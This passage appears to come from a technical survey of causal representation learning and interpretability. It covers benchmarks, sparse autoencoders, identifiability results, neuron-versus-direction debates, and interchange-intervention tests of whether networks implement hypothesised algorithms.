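In 2022, Brehmer and colleagues tested the model on two kinds of simulated images. Causal3DIdent shows an object under a coloured spotlight, and its three variables are the object's colour, the spotlight's colour and the spotlight's position. They made six versions of it with different causal graphs. CausalCircuit shows a robot arm that presses buttons to switch on three lights, some of which affect others. The table gives the disentanglement score, which is 1 if each learned coordinate helps predict only one true variable.

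| Method | Causal3DIdent (average) | CausalCircuit |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit latent causal model | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| The same model without causal links | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Plain variational autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Slot attention | 0.60 | 0.38 |

With the standard discovery algorithm, the model found the correct graph every time. The version without causal links also inferred every intervention target correctly on CausalCircuit, but scored only 0.34. It probably kept the noise encodings as its variables, so identifying which coordinate changed was not enough to recover the causal variables.

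These were easy conditions. The simulator provided perfectly matched pairs with interventions on every variable, and for CausalCircuit the researchers first compressed each image into 16 numbers. The model had difficulty when the lights could only be on or off, and on simple synthetic data it was reliable only up to about ten variables.

It did less well on newer scenes. *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline on eight tasks with objects such as dominoes, gears and springs. The older model's graphs contained between 2 and 17 errors, counting missing, extra and reversed arrows. The new system's graphs contained between 0 and 9, although the older model did better on two tasks. The new system had an advantage in this comparison because it trains on labels for the variables.

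### Choosing the number of coordinates

An encoder with too few latent coordinates has to leave some features out. *Predictive Closure* (2026) examines which ones a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) leaves out. A JEPA predicts the representation of the next observation instead of its pixels. Its objective favours the set of features, among those that fit, whose current values carry the most information about that same set's next values. The usefulness of a feature therefore depends on which others the encoder keeps. For example, the colour of a traffic light that changes at random doesn't predict the light's next colour, but it does predict whether a car will move off, so the light is more useful to keep if the representation also includes the car.

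With too many coordinates, the encoder can store a variable twice or spread it over several coordinates. If someone then changes only one copy, the other keeps its old value and the decoder receives conflicting values. Extra coordinates that collapse are harmless because they carry no information, so it is usually safer to start with too many and check which ones respond to the data. Using exactly as many coordinates as variables doesn't guarantee success either. CITRIS did no better with that number in the optical experiment of *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*.

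### Finding out why training failed

That experiment also shows how to narrow down the cause of a failure. The researchers controlled a coloured light source and two rotating polarisers, and a camera recorded the light that passed through them. They ran each method on the real recordings and on a noise-free simulation of the same device.

The contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues had an MCC of 0.89 on simulated images but only 0.29 on real ones, where five random seeds also produced very different graphs. Since the training procedure worked in the simulation, the researchers attribute the failure to noise in the real images, which the method assumes is absent. CITRIS failed on both simulated and real images, so the cause may be the training, the architecture or the amount of data.

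A third method, which trains an encoder to extract what several views share, failed to recover the polariser angles from the images. The same encoder recovered them almost perfectly when trained on labels (R² = 0.993). So the images contained the angles and the network was large enough to extract them, but training on the method's own objective didn't make the encoder learn them. This check requires only a few thousand labelled images.

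Details that papers barely mention can also determine whether a method works. The contrastive method failed when the noise in the causal model had a nonzero mean, and it worked better with a deeper image encoder than the original. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence for a method. It is safer to train with several seeds and compare the learned variables, because if they disagree, at least one of the encoders is wrong.

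### Which objective to combine with a causal constraint

Comparing objectives requires realistic data with known causes. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides about 200,000 simulated images and 3 million video frames, according to its abstract (the body of the paper gives 300 million frames). Its 24 scenes cover people in rooms, physics experiments, robots and traffic, and each has from 3 to more than 100 variables.

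Existing methods did poorly on three of the physics scenes. The best method had an average MCC of 0.58 and an R² of 0.91, while a network trained on the true variables had an average MCC of 0.99. R² here is computed with a second network that can use the whole representation, so a high R² with a low MCC suggests the information is there but entangled. ("Scoring learned variables against known causes" covers the flaws in both scores.) The method relies on knowing which environment each image came from. When Chen and colleagues gave it wrong environment labels for the images of people, R² fell to −6.8, far worse than guessing the average every time.

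In May 2026, Li and colleagues used CausalVerse to test how much the training objective matters when the causal constraint stays the same. For video they chose a robot scene with 57 variables and a constraint on how the latent variables change over time. For images they chose a ball on a slope, with seven variables and a prior that depends on the camera view. They kept the network and the constraint fixed and changed only the task:

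| Training objective | Video MCC | Video R² | Image MCC | Image R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the input | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive: pick the matching view or next frame | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Reconstruct a clean image from a corrupted one | – | – | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Predict the next frame | 0.24 | 0.82 | – | – |
| Predict another view | – | – | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Predict which cluster the input belongs to | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
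| Reconstruct hidden parts of the input | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Reconstruct the network's own features | 0.08 | 0.69 | – | – |

For images, "reconstruct" means rebuilding the features of a frozen pretrained network, not the pixels, so the image results provide little evidence about how well pixel reconstruction works.

Contrastive training helped most in both settings, and training the encoder to remove corruption also helped with images. The image pairs showed the same scene from different views, which probably trained the encoder to discard the camera's viewpoint and keep information about the ball. Reconstructing the network's own features may have failed because the encoder can make that task easier by producing simpler features.

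The ranking depends on the constraint. With a different constraint, which makes each coordinate affect only a few image features, plain reconstruction had an MCC of 0.40. Hiding parts of the image now raised it slightly, to 0.43, and training to remove corruption raised it to 0.47. Li and colleagues did not try contrastive training with this constraint. They report one score per objective and no spread over random seeds, so gaps as small as 0.24 against 0.25 can't be distinguished from noise.

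The best video encoder had an R² of 0.92 but an MCC of only 0.36, which suggests that most of the robot's state could be predicted from its representation, but the state variables were still entangled in it.

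## Reading causal variables from a pretrained network's embeddings

An engineer can also look for causal variables in a pretrained network instead of training an encoder. Such a network has usually learned only a prediction task, such as predicting the next token of a text. Its embeddings contain whatever helped with that task, and nothing in its training assigned one variable to each coordinate.

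### What a predictor has to store

A language model typically computes the probability of the next token y after a text x as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

where f(x) is the last embedding the model computes, g(y) is a learned vector for token y, and the sum runs over all tokens y′. The denominator cancels when we compare two tokens:

log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)).

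Now suppose a second model, with embeddings f′ and token vectors g′, makes exactly the same predictions for every text. If both embeddings have m coordinates, we can pick m tokens besides y₀ and make the differences g(y) − g(y₀) the columns of a square matrix L, and do the same with g′ to get L′. Equal predictions then mean that Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and if L is invertible,

f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ f′(x).

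The matrix on the right is the same for every text, so two models with the same predictions have the same final embeddings up to a linear map (Roeder et al., 2021).

L is invertible if the model has m + 1 tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent, which is the "diversity condition". An embedding of 768 numbers needs 769 such tokens, and most language models have tens of thousands to choose from. A network that only answers yes or no has a single difference vector, so its predictions determine the embedding along only one direction. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider the condition mild in *Concept Component Analysis*, repeating Roeder's argument that exact dependence between the vectors has probability zero after random initialisation and training. This argument doesn't rule out near-dependence, which makes the inverse of L very large, so two models that differ slightly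 in their predictions could differ a lot in their embeddings.

The same algebra implies that two texts with the same predictions have the same final embedding, because the log ratios determine f(x). A customer's name may matter at the end of a letter, but if it doesn't affect the model's prediction of the word after "I am writing to", the final embedding at that point doesn't encode it. Embeddings from earlier layers can still encode the name, because the model uses them when it processes later tokens.

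### Why a linear map is not enough

For example, a model could have two coordinates, t for positive tone and s for the subject of mortgages, and three tokens: "the" with vector (0, 0), "excellent" with (1, 0) and "mortgage" with (0, 1). A text with t = 2 and s = 1 would give the tokens scores of 0, 2 and 1.

Another model stores (t + s, t − s), which is (3, 1) for this text. Its vector for "excellent" is (½, ½) and its vector for "mortgage" is (½, −½), so the scores are again 0, 2 and 1. The two models make the same predictions for every text. But adding 1 to the second model's first coordinate raises the scores of both "excellent" and "mortgage" by half a point, so it changes both the tone and the subject.

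The statistics of the embeddings don't always help to separate the two. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives an example with independent standard normal concepts, whose joint distribution, as before, stays the same after a rotation. Any method that separates the concepts has to make a further assumption.

### Do next-token predictors learn concepts?

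Liu and colleagues go further and relate the embedding to the concepts behind the text. In their model, a set of discrete concepts z₁, …, z_ℓ, such as tense, topic and tone, generates both the text so far and the next token. The concepts may depend on one another in any way. Under three conditions, they prove that

f(x) ≈ A [log p(z₁ | x); …; log p(z_ℓ | x)] + b,

where the brackets hold the log probability of every possible value of every concept, given the text. The embedding is a linear mixture of these log probabilities.

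Diversity is one of three conditions. The second is that the text so far almost determines the concepts, which would be untrue of a sarcastic letter whose tone only becomes clear in the last line. The third limits how much any two next tokens can differ in what they reveal about the concepts, and it gets stricter as the text comes closer to determining them. This looks like a strong assumption, although Liu and colleagues find it intuitive because each token relates to only a few concepts. For example, "chair" and "Stuhl" mean the same thing in English and German, but either one makes the language of the text nearly certain. If language is a concept, this pair alone violates the condition.

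Even where the theorem holds, A is unknown and mixes the concepts together, as in the model that stored t + s. If there are more concepts than coordinates, no linear map can undo A. The concepts are whatever discrete variables satisfy the model, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they match human concepts or that the network uses them.

### Sparse autoencoders

The usual extra assumption is sparsity, meaning that only a few concepts are present at a time. Suppose most texts either have a tone or mention a mortgage, but not both. Their embeddings are then (t, 0) or (0, s) in the first model, with one non-zero number each, and (t, t) or (s, −s) in the second, with two. Choosing the model with fewer non-zero numbers therefore picks out the separate variables. This would not work if praise and mortgages always appeared together.

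A sparse autoencoder applies this preference to a trained network's embeddings. A common version computes

z = TopK(W(x − b)) and x̂ = Dz + b,

where x is now the embedding. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. Each column of D is a direction, and together they form the "dictionary". Training adjusts W, D and b to minimise ‖x − x̂‖², the squared error of the rebuilt embedding. A typical autoencoder might rewrite 768 numbers as a sum of 40 directions out of 4,096. People then look at the texts that activate a direction most, and give it a name. A named feature can serve as a text attribute, like politeness, that nobody had to define in advance.

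The method became popular after Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons were the wrong unit for understanding a network. Many neurons respond to unrelated things. In an image model, for example, the same neuron was active for pictures of cats' faces and for pictures of car fronts. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by storing the concepts in overlapping directions, which a larger dictionary could separate.

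Sparse autoencoders are trained to reconstruct embeddings accurately from few directions, which they can do even if those directions aren't causal variables. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, cite a test in which autoencoders with frozen random encoders and decoders did about as well at editing and probing as fully trained ones.

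### One concept, several features

A larger dictionary often replaces one general feature with several narrow ones. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes this "feature splitting" using dogs as an example. It builds on evidence that a language model represents "corgi" as the sum of a vector for "dog" and a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

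This sum suggests why sparsity encourages splitting. An autoencoder with one feature for "dog" and another for the corgi part needs both to reconstruct a corgi's embedding. With a single feature that points along the sum, it needs only one and can use the other for something else. If the dictionary is large enough, every common breed gets its own feature, and the "dog" feature may represent only the uncommon breeds. An analyst who deletes the "dog" feature to test how a model behaves without information about dogs will then fail to remove the information about corgis.

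Muchane and colleagues build the hierarchy into the autoencoder. Each general feature has its own small autoencoder, which runs only when the general feature is active and adds at most one specific feature. On embeddings from Gemma 2-2B, a small Google language model, this design reconstructed the embeddings better than an ordinary autoencoder. One general feature, for marriage, had specific features that included engagement and divorce. Divorce is not a kind of marriage in the way that a corgi is a kind of dog, so the general feature is closer to a topic than to a category. Switching on the marriage feature is therefore ambiguous in the same way as raising total cholesterol, because it leaves open which specific feature, such as engagement or divorce, goes with it.

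### Different seeds, different features

As Squires and Ravikumar note, training the same autoencoder twice on the same data with different random seeds can give very different features. The dictionary can differ, and even with the same dictionary, different features can be active. Suppose the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the embedding is (1.2, 1.6). The embedding equals 2 times the third direction, but also 1.2 times the first plus 1.6 times the second. If up to two features may be active, both descriptions are allowed and reconstruct the embedding exactly. Deleting the third feature would remove the whole embedding under the first description and nothing under the second.

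Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that some dictionaries always allow such alternatives. They also prove a positive result. Two training runs will nearly agree, up to the order and sign of the features, if three conditions hold:

- Both runs rebuild the embeddings accurately.
- Features that are active in the same input, or in any two inputs taken together, are close to perpendicular.
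- The features occur in enough different combinations and strengths, so that no two always appear together.

They added three changes to the ordinary autoencoder, one at a time. They let features take negative values, so that a direction and its opposite don't need separate features. They penalized overlap between features that are likely to be active together. And they replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its choice of features over five steps. The table compares pairs of runs with different seeds. "Directions" is the average similarity of matched directions, where 1 means identical. "Active" is the share of features active in both runs, out of those active in either.

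| Autoencoder | Artificial data: directions | Artificial data: active | Language model: directions | Language model: active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative values | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With the overlap penalty as well | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The full set of changes removed nearly all the instability on the artificial data, which came from a known dictionary of random directions. On embeddings from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the same changes made the features slightly less stable than those of the ordinary autoencoder. With 40 active features per run, a share of 0.40 means that two runs have about 23 features in common. Allowing negative values raised the number in common to about 31.

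The five-step encoder also had the lowest reconstruction error on Pythia, so an engineer choosing an autoencoder by that error would have picked the least stable one. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining difficulty comes from training. Another possibility is that real embeddings aren't sums of a few fixed directions, in which case there is no true dictionary to find.

Agreement between seeds is only a minimum requirement, as Nelson and colleagues say, because two runs can learn the same useless features. One benchmark tests whether deleting features removes an unwanted correlation. The ordinary autoencoder scored 0.38 on it and the three more elaborate versions scored between 0.29 and 0.35, although the test may favour features for which zero means "absent".

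### Unmixing with a theory

Liu and colleagues use their theorem to design a different autoencoder, called Concept Component Analysis. If the embedding is a linear mixture of log probabilities, a linear encoder should be able to unmix it. The theorem gives no reason for the nonlinear step in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, so their method drops it and adds standard measures against overfitting.

It also applies sparsity to probabilities rather than directly to the learned numbers, which are log probabilities. A concept value that is certainly present has probability 1 and log probability 0, while one with probability 0.001 has log probability −6.9. Pushing the learned numbers towards zero, as usual, would therefore push every concept towards "present". Liu and colleagues instead use the exponential function to turn the numbers back into probabilities, and encourage only a few of them to be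 large.

Liu and colleagues built 12 versions of the method and report advantages over sparse autoencoders on three families of language models and in a further test with 113 datasets. These results support the method as a practical tool, but they are weaker evidence for the theory, because the method could work even if the theory is wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that several sparse solutions may fit an embedding equally well.

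In *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead apply causal representation learning directly to the embeddings. They assume that each embedding is a linear, invertible function of its concepts, and that each concept is a linear function of other concepts at the same token and at earlier ones, plus noise. Training minimises the reconstruction error, the size of the noise and the number of causal links. If the links are sparse and the concepts vary enough, the data determine the concepts up to order and scale. If linked concepts also have different causes at earlier tokens, the data determine the graph too. Song and colleagues model the noise with a sharply peaked Laplace distribution because, with normally distributed noise, rotated versions of the concepts could fit the data equally well.

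All the embeddings in such a graph come from one layer of a transformer, which computes its output for each token from the layer below. Changing the layer's output at one token therefore doesn't affect its output at the next token, unless the change leads the model to write a different word. An arrow from "question" at one token to "answer" at a later one may describe how texts develop, but it can't be a mechanism inside that layer.

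### Removing a unit and removing a direction

Instead of learning new features, researchers can use parts the network already has. A neuron is one hidden unit in a feed-forward layer, which processes each token's embedding separately. An active neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the embedding. A direction is any fixed combination of the embedding's coordinates, and many neurons can add to the same direction. A block is a group of coordinates or directions that together represent one variable.

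*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, June 2026) compares neurons and directions. Oskin trained a language model with 125 million parameters in which logical units make up a quarter of each feed-forward layer. Each unit computes two values between 0 and 1, A and B, and outputs A × B ("A and B") and A × (1 − B) ("A but not B"). One unit in the first layer separates common function tokens, such as "the" and the comma, from content words such as "Nintendo".

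Removing this readable unit changed the model's loss by less than 0.001 nats, which corresponds to a change of about 0.1% in the typical probability of the correct token. Oskin then removed the direction that separates function words from content words from the layer's whole output. This raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same size. Removing the direction that matches a unit responding to sentence boundaries raised the loss 228 times as much as removing a random one.

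Removing a single unit has little effect because other units carry the same signal. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 units each supply 2% of a signal. Removing one unit takes away only 2% of the signal, while removing the direction they share takes away all of it. Oskin concludes that a unit's activity is good evidence that the network is using a feature, even though the network can do without that unit, and that removing single units understates how much a feature matters.

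Removing a direction is a much bigger intervention than removing a unit, which explains part of the gap. The ratios also depend on how little effect removing a random direction has. The evidence comes from two directions in one small model with an unusual design.

### The case for neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* defended neurons as units of interpretation, arguing that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. According to the essay, the image model with so many confusing neurons had design faults that overloaded its last layers. After ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. The essay also estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main function, when positive and negative activity are counted separately. Cammarata,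 who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the embedding as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

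In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as sparse. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) checked this on 23 open models by measuring how many neurons a model must keep for each token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose about twentyfold. Following every active neuron is therefore more work in a larger model, however clear each neuron is.

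These findings fit Oskin's better than the papers' opposing titles suggest. Shone and Dunlap also report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which generally represent related concepts. So a neuron may be a good unit for reading a variable but a poor one for setting it. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, classifiers trained on labels were usually better than neurons at detecting harmful text. But adding the vector that a neuron writes steered models about as well as trained methods did. This intervention uses the neuron to find a direction, then changes the activations along it.

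### Do directions have definite effects?

Features found by sparse autoencoders often seem to lack the definite effects that a causal variable needs. Hoang and colleagues removed individual features from Gemma-2-2B, each in many contexts, and recorded how the scores of every possible next token changed. The changes from removing a feature rarely had one consistent direction. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects than features tied to operations such as copying, but even these effects usually spanned several directions.

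This means that most features can't be turned up or down to get the same effect in every prompt, but they could still be causal variables. For example, when a prompt repeats a string of words, a copying feature raises the score of whichever word came next the first time. Removing the feature lowers the score of "enlarged" in one prompt and of a different word in another, so the changes point in many directions even though the mechanism is the same. A structural causal model allows for this, because one variable's effect can depend on the values of others.

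More worryingly, whether a feature is causally necessary depends partly on the autoencoder it came from. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied the simplest features, those that respond to a single word. Deleting one lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of 208 tests across models, autoencoders and layers. But on the same base model, deleting a word's feature did lasting damage with some families of autoencoders, while with another, LlamaScope, the word returned to near its old rank 96–98% of the time.

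The debate may get less attention in future. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing whole networks into components, and towards monitoring and explaining misbehaviour.

### Blocks and the changes they survive

If a concept takes up several coordinates, the engineer can treat the whole group, or block, as one variable. The slots that represent objects in images are blocks, and the features of a split concept might form one too. The coordinates inside a block are usually arbitrary, so two networks may store the same block differently. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, work out when this difference matters.

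They start from a constructive abstraction, in which each high-level concept has its own block of coordinates. They then re-express the coordinates with an invertible function T and ask whether each concept still has its own block, and whether setting that block still sets the concept. They prove that T preserves every abstraction built on the blocks if and only if it consists of an invertible change inside each block, followed by a reordering of the coordinates. An engineer must also keep track of where each block went and how to read it.

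Suppose a block encodes the position of a ball that is a centimetres east and b centimetres north. One network stores (a, b) in its block and another stores (a + b, a − b). To move the ball from (1, 1) to (3, 1), an engineer sets the first network's block to (3, 1) or the second's to (4, 2), and the intervention is the same. The engineer has to set the whole block, because changing only the first number in the second network, from 2 to 4, would give (4, 0), which puts the ball at (2, 2).

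A change across blocks can destroy the causal meaning. Zaghw and colleagues show this with two yes-or-no variables, each a block of its own, and

T(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ XOR x₂, x₂).

XOR is 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal. Let x₁ = 1 mean that a complaint is polite and x₂ = 1 that it concerns a mortgage. The new coordinates are y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 if the complaint has exactly one of these properties, and y₂ = x₂. No information is lost, because x₁ = y₁ XOR y₂. The table shows the effect of setting y₁ to 0.

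| Complaint | (x₁, x₂) | (y₁, y₂) | After setting y₁ to 0 | Back in the old coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude, other subject | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0): rude |
| Rude, mortgage | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1): polite |
| Polite, other subject | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0): rude |
| Polite, mortgage | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1): polite |

The same edit makes mortgage complaints polite and all others rude. To make every complaint rude (x₁ = 0), the engineer would have to set y₁ to 0 XOR y₂ = y₂, which copies the current value of one coordinate into another instead of setting a variable to a fixed value. Reading the tone requires both coordinates and reading the subject requires y₂, so the two concepts can't have separate blocks. With interventions translated in this way, the two models still agree on every outcome, but the engineer can no longer find the tone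 in one place and set it there. Alignment maps try to undo such a mixture ("Testing by intervention whether a network uses a variable").

The linear map between two predictors can also mix two blocks, for example by replacing tone and subject with their sum and difference. An edit found in one model may therefore not work on the same coordinates in another, even if both models make identical predictions.

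Some mixtures are harmless. For example, suppose the yes-or-no coordinates x₁ and x₂ form one block, x₃ and x₄ form another, and the concepts are x₁ XOR x₂ and x₃ XOR x₄. Replacing x₁ with x₁ XOR x₃ and x₂ with x₂ XOR x₃ mixes the blocks, but x₃ enters the first concept twice and cancels out, so neither concept changes. The theorem only guarantees that a mixture breaks at least one abstraction, the one that keeps the full value of every block.

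Zaghw and colleagues also tried to transfer edits from one trained network to another. They generated data from two pairs of numbers and trained a reference autoencoder and ten others, each with two blocks of two coordinates. Only four of the ten rebuilt the data accurately enough to use. For these four, they fitted a separate map for each block, edited a block in the reference network to change one of its two numbers, and transferred the edited block. Many block values would have set that number correctly, so they chose the one closest to the old value. The result matched the correct output with a normalised error of at most 0.012, not much above the error of about 0.008 without any edit.

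This was an easy test, because the networks had the same additive structure as the data and labelled examples showed which block held which concept. In a pretrained language model, nobody knows the blocks in advance. An engineer could propose a block by grouping the features that a sparse autoencoder has split a concept into. The guarantee would then apply to a second autoencoder only if its features differed from the first one's only within those groups. Counting the features shared by autoencoders trained from two seeds doesn't test this.

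## Testing by intervention whether a network uses a variable

After "The keys next to the counter", a competent language model predicts "are", not "is". Suppose a classifier can predict whether the subject is singular or plural from some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. Those activations then contain the information needed to choose the verb, but the model may be using other activations to choose it.

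Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders to split the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, into features. Only some of the features that marked plural nouns affected the verb when altered. Removing those features from a plural subject made the model produce a singular verb. The corresponding singular features had less effect, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default. Two larger models gave similar results.

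### Swapping part of one run into another

Deleting a feature can show that it matters, but not that it does the job of a particular variable in a particular algorithm. The usual test for that is an interchange intervention. Suppose the hypothesis is that the model works out the number of the subject and then picks the verb to match. The test has five steps:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as "The key next to the counter", for which it predicts "is".
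2. Run it on a source input, such as "The men next to the counter", and save the activations at one layer and one token.
3. Run the base input again, but replace the part of the activations thought to hold the number with the same part from the source. Then let the network finish.
4. Do the same in the algorithm. Keep the base sentence, but give the variable "number" its value from the source. The algorithm now predicts "are".
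5. Compare the two outputs.

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the outputs agree. If they agree for 930 of 1,000 pairs, the accuracy is 93%. How strong this evidence is depends on the pairs, because a swap that does nothing scores 50% if the base and source have the same number in half of them.

It is often hard to know which part to swap. In a toy network, let n be +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and let t be +1 for a thing and −1 for a person. One neuron stores n + t and another stores n − t, and the network predicts "are" if their sum is positive.

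| Run | First neuron | Second neuron | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The key" | 0 | −2 | is |
| Source: "The men" | 0 | 2 | are |
| Base with the first neuron swapped | 0 | −2 | is |
| Base with the second neuron swapped | 0 | 2 | are |
| Base with n swapped | 2 | 0 | are |

Swapping the first neuron changes nothing. Swapping the second produces the right verb but also changes the subject from a thing to a person. Only swapping n, which is spread over both neurons, gives the activations for "The keys".

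*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which looks for such directions by training. It rotates the activations, swaps the first k coordinates and rotates back:

h′ = R⁻¹( S R h_source + (I − S) R h_base ).

Here h stands for the activations, R is the rotation, I is the identity matrix, and S keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero. Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts R so that the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's prediction as often as possible. The researcher then measures the accuracy on new pairs. In the toy network, R is a 45-degree rotation that turns the two neurons into multiples of n and t. The researcher normally chooses k by hand, but a version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it during training.

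R is a simple alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses the activations so that parts of them can match an algorithm's variables.

The 2023 paper found perfect matches for two variables. One recorded whether two inputs were equal, and the other whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal". The researchers could break the entailment variable down into parts that represented the identities of the words, but they could not break down the equality variable in this way. The perfect match for entailment therefore didn't establish that the network had computed it as a single quantity.

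Some researchers still draw strong conclusions from a high score. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), for example, takes it to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesised algorithm. Whether that follows depends on how flexible the alignment map is.

### How any network can match any algorithm

Rotations can't undo some mixtures, such as the XOR of a complaint's tone and subject, which is a reason to allow more flexible maps.

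Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, worked out what happens without any restriction on the map. They proved that some alignment map then gives a perfect match between any algorithm and any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, as texts do, even if the list is infinite.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
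- For every layer and every output, some setting of the layer's activations produces that output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

An absurd algorithm shows how the proof works. It records whether the subject noun has an even or odd number of letters, then checks that record against the noun. It outputs the right verb if they match and the wrong verb if they don't. In an ordinary run they always match, so the verb is always right. But replacing the record in a run on "The key" (three letters) with the one from "The door" (four letters) makes the algorithm output "are".

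No language model is likely to work like this, but an unrestricted alignment map can make it look as if one does. Because the activations contain all the information about the input, the map can identify the whole sentence from them. It puts "odd" or "even" in one coordinate and the identity of the sentence in the others. After the swap, the coordinates hold "even" together with "The key next to the counter", a combination that no real sentence produces. The map can therefore translate this combination back into any unused activations, and in the proof it uses ones that make the network output "are". The letter counting and the choice of verb happen in the map, and the network only turns the resulting activations into output.

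The theorem guarantees that such a map exists but doesn't guarantee that it can be learned from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore also trained flexible maps, built from reversible neural networks, on a task called indirect object identification. If a text introduces Juana and Kristi and then continues "Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second.

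The experiments used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones had learned the task. Accuracy on held-out pairs was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size, which had learned nothing. The largest model began to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect accuracy at every stage of the model's training. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

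A second experiment used a small network that takes two pairs of objects and classifies whether both pairs match or both differ. With rotations, the accuracy for variables such as "the first pair matches" dropped sharply in the third layer. With flexible maps, the drop disappeared, and even a randomly initialised network reached over 80%. So a claim that a variable is in one layer and not another can depend on the choice of map.

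Researchers who allow only linear maps may therefore miss variables that the network stores in other ways, but if they allow any map, they learn nothing about the network from a match. There is no principled way to choose a limit between these extremes. In the language model experiment, the results with linear maps looked more sensible because their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this impression into a formal argument. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network did on the task itself, so they may have partly learned the task too.

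### Restricting the map and testing it on new inputs

One reply is to use only linear maps anyway. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give the possible reason that later parts of a system can easily read information stored along a direction. They knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. However, some small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence did store variables non-linearly, using a vector's direction for each symbol and its length for the symbol's position in the sequence.

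Geiger and colleagues don't think linearity settles the matter. They compare the theorem to an old argument in philosophy that almost any object runs any program if the mapping between physical states and the program's states is loose enough. They accept that a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, if any alignment map at all makes the two agree, because the map lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such match explains the network's behaviour, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs.

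One example is a child who can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces match in the same way. If the child uses a variable for "same", they should also be able to judge pairs of arrows pointing up or down. We would have no reason to expect this from a map that works by identifying each familiar input.

The experiments of Sutter and colleagues partly support this reply, because their flexible map had low accuracy on the Juana and Kristi task when the test sentences used names that were absent from training. But Geiger and colleagues overstate the difficulty when they say that the maps were strikingly hard to find. Maps were hard to find for one algorithm for the small network, where accuracy stayed around 50%, but not for the language models that reached 100%.

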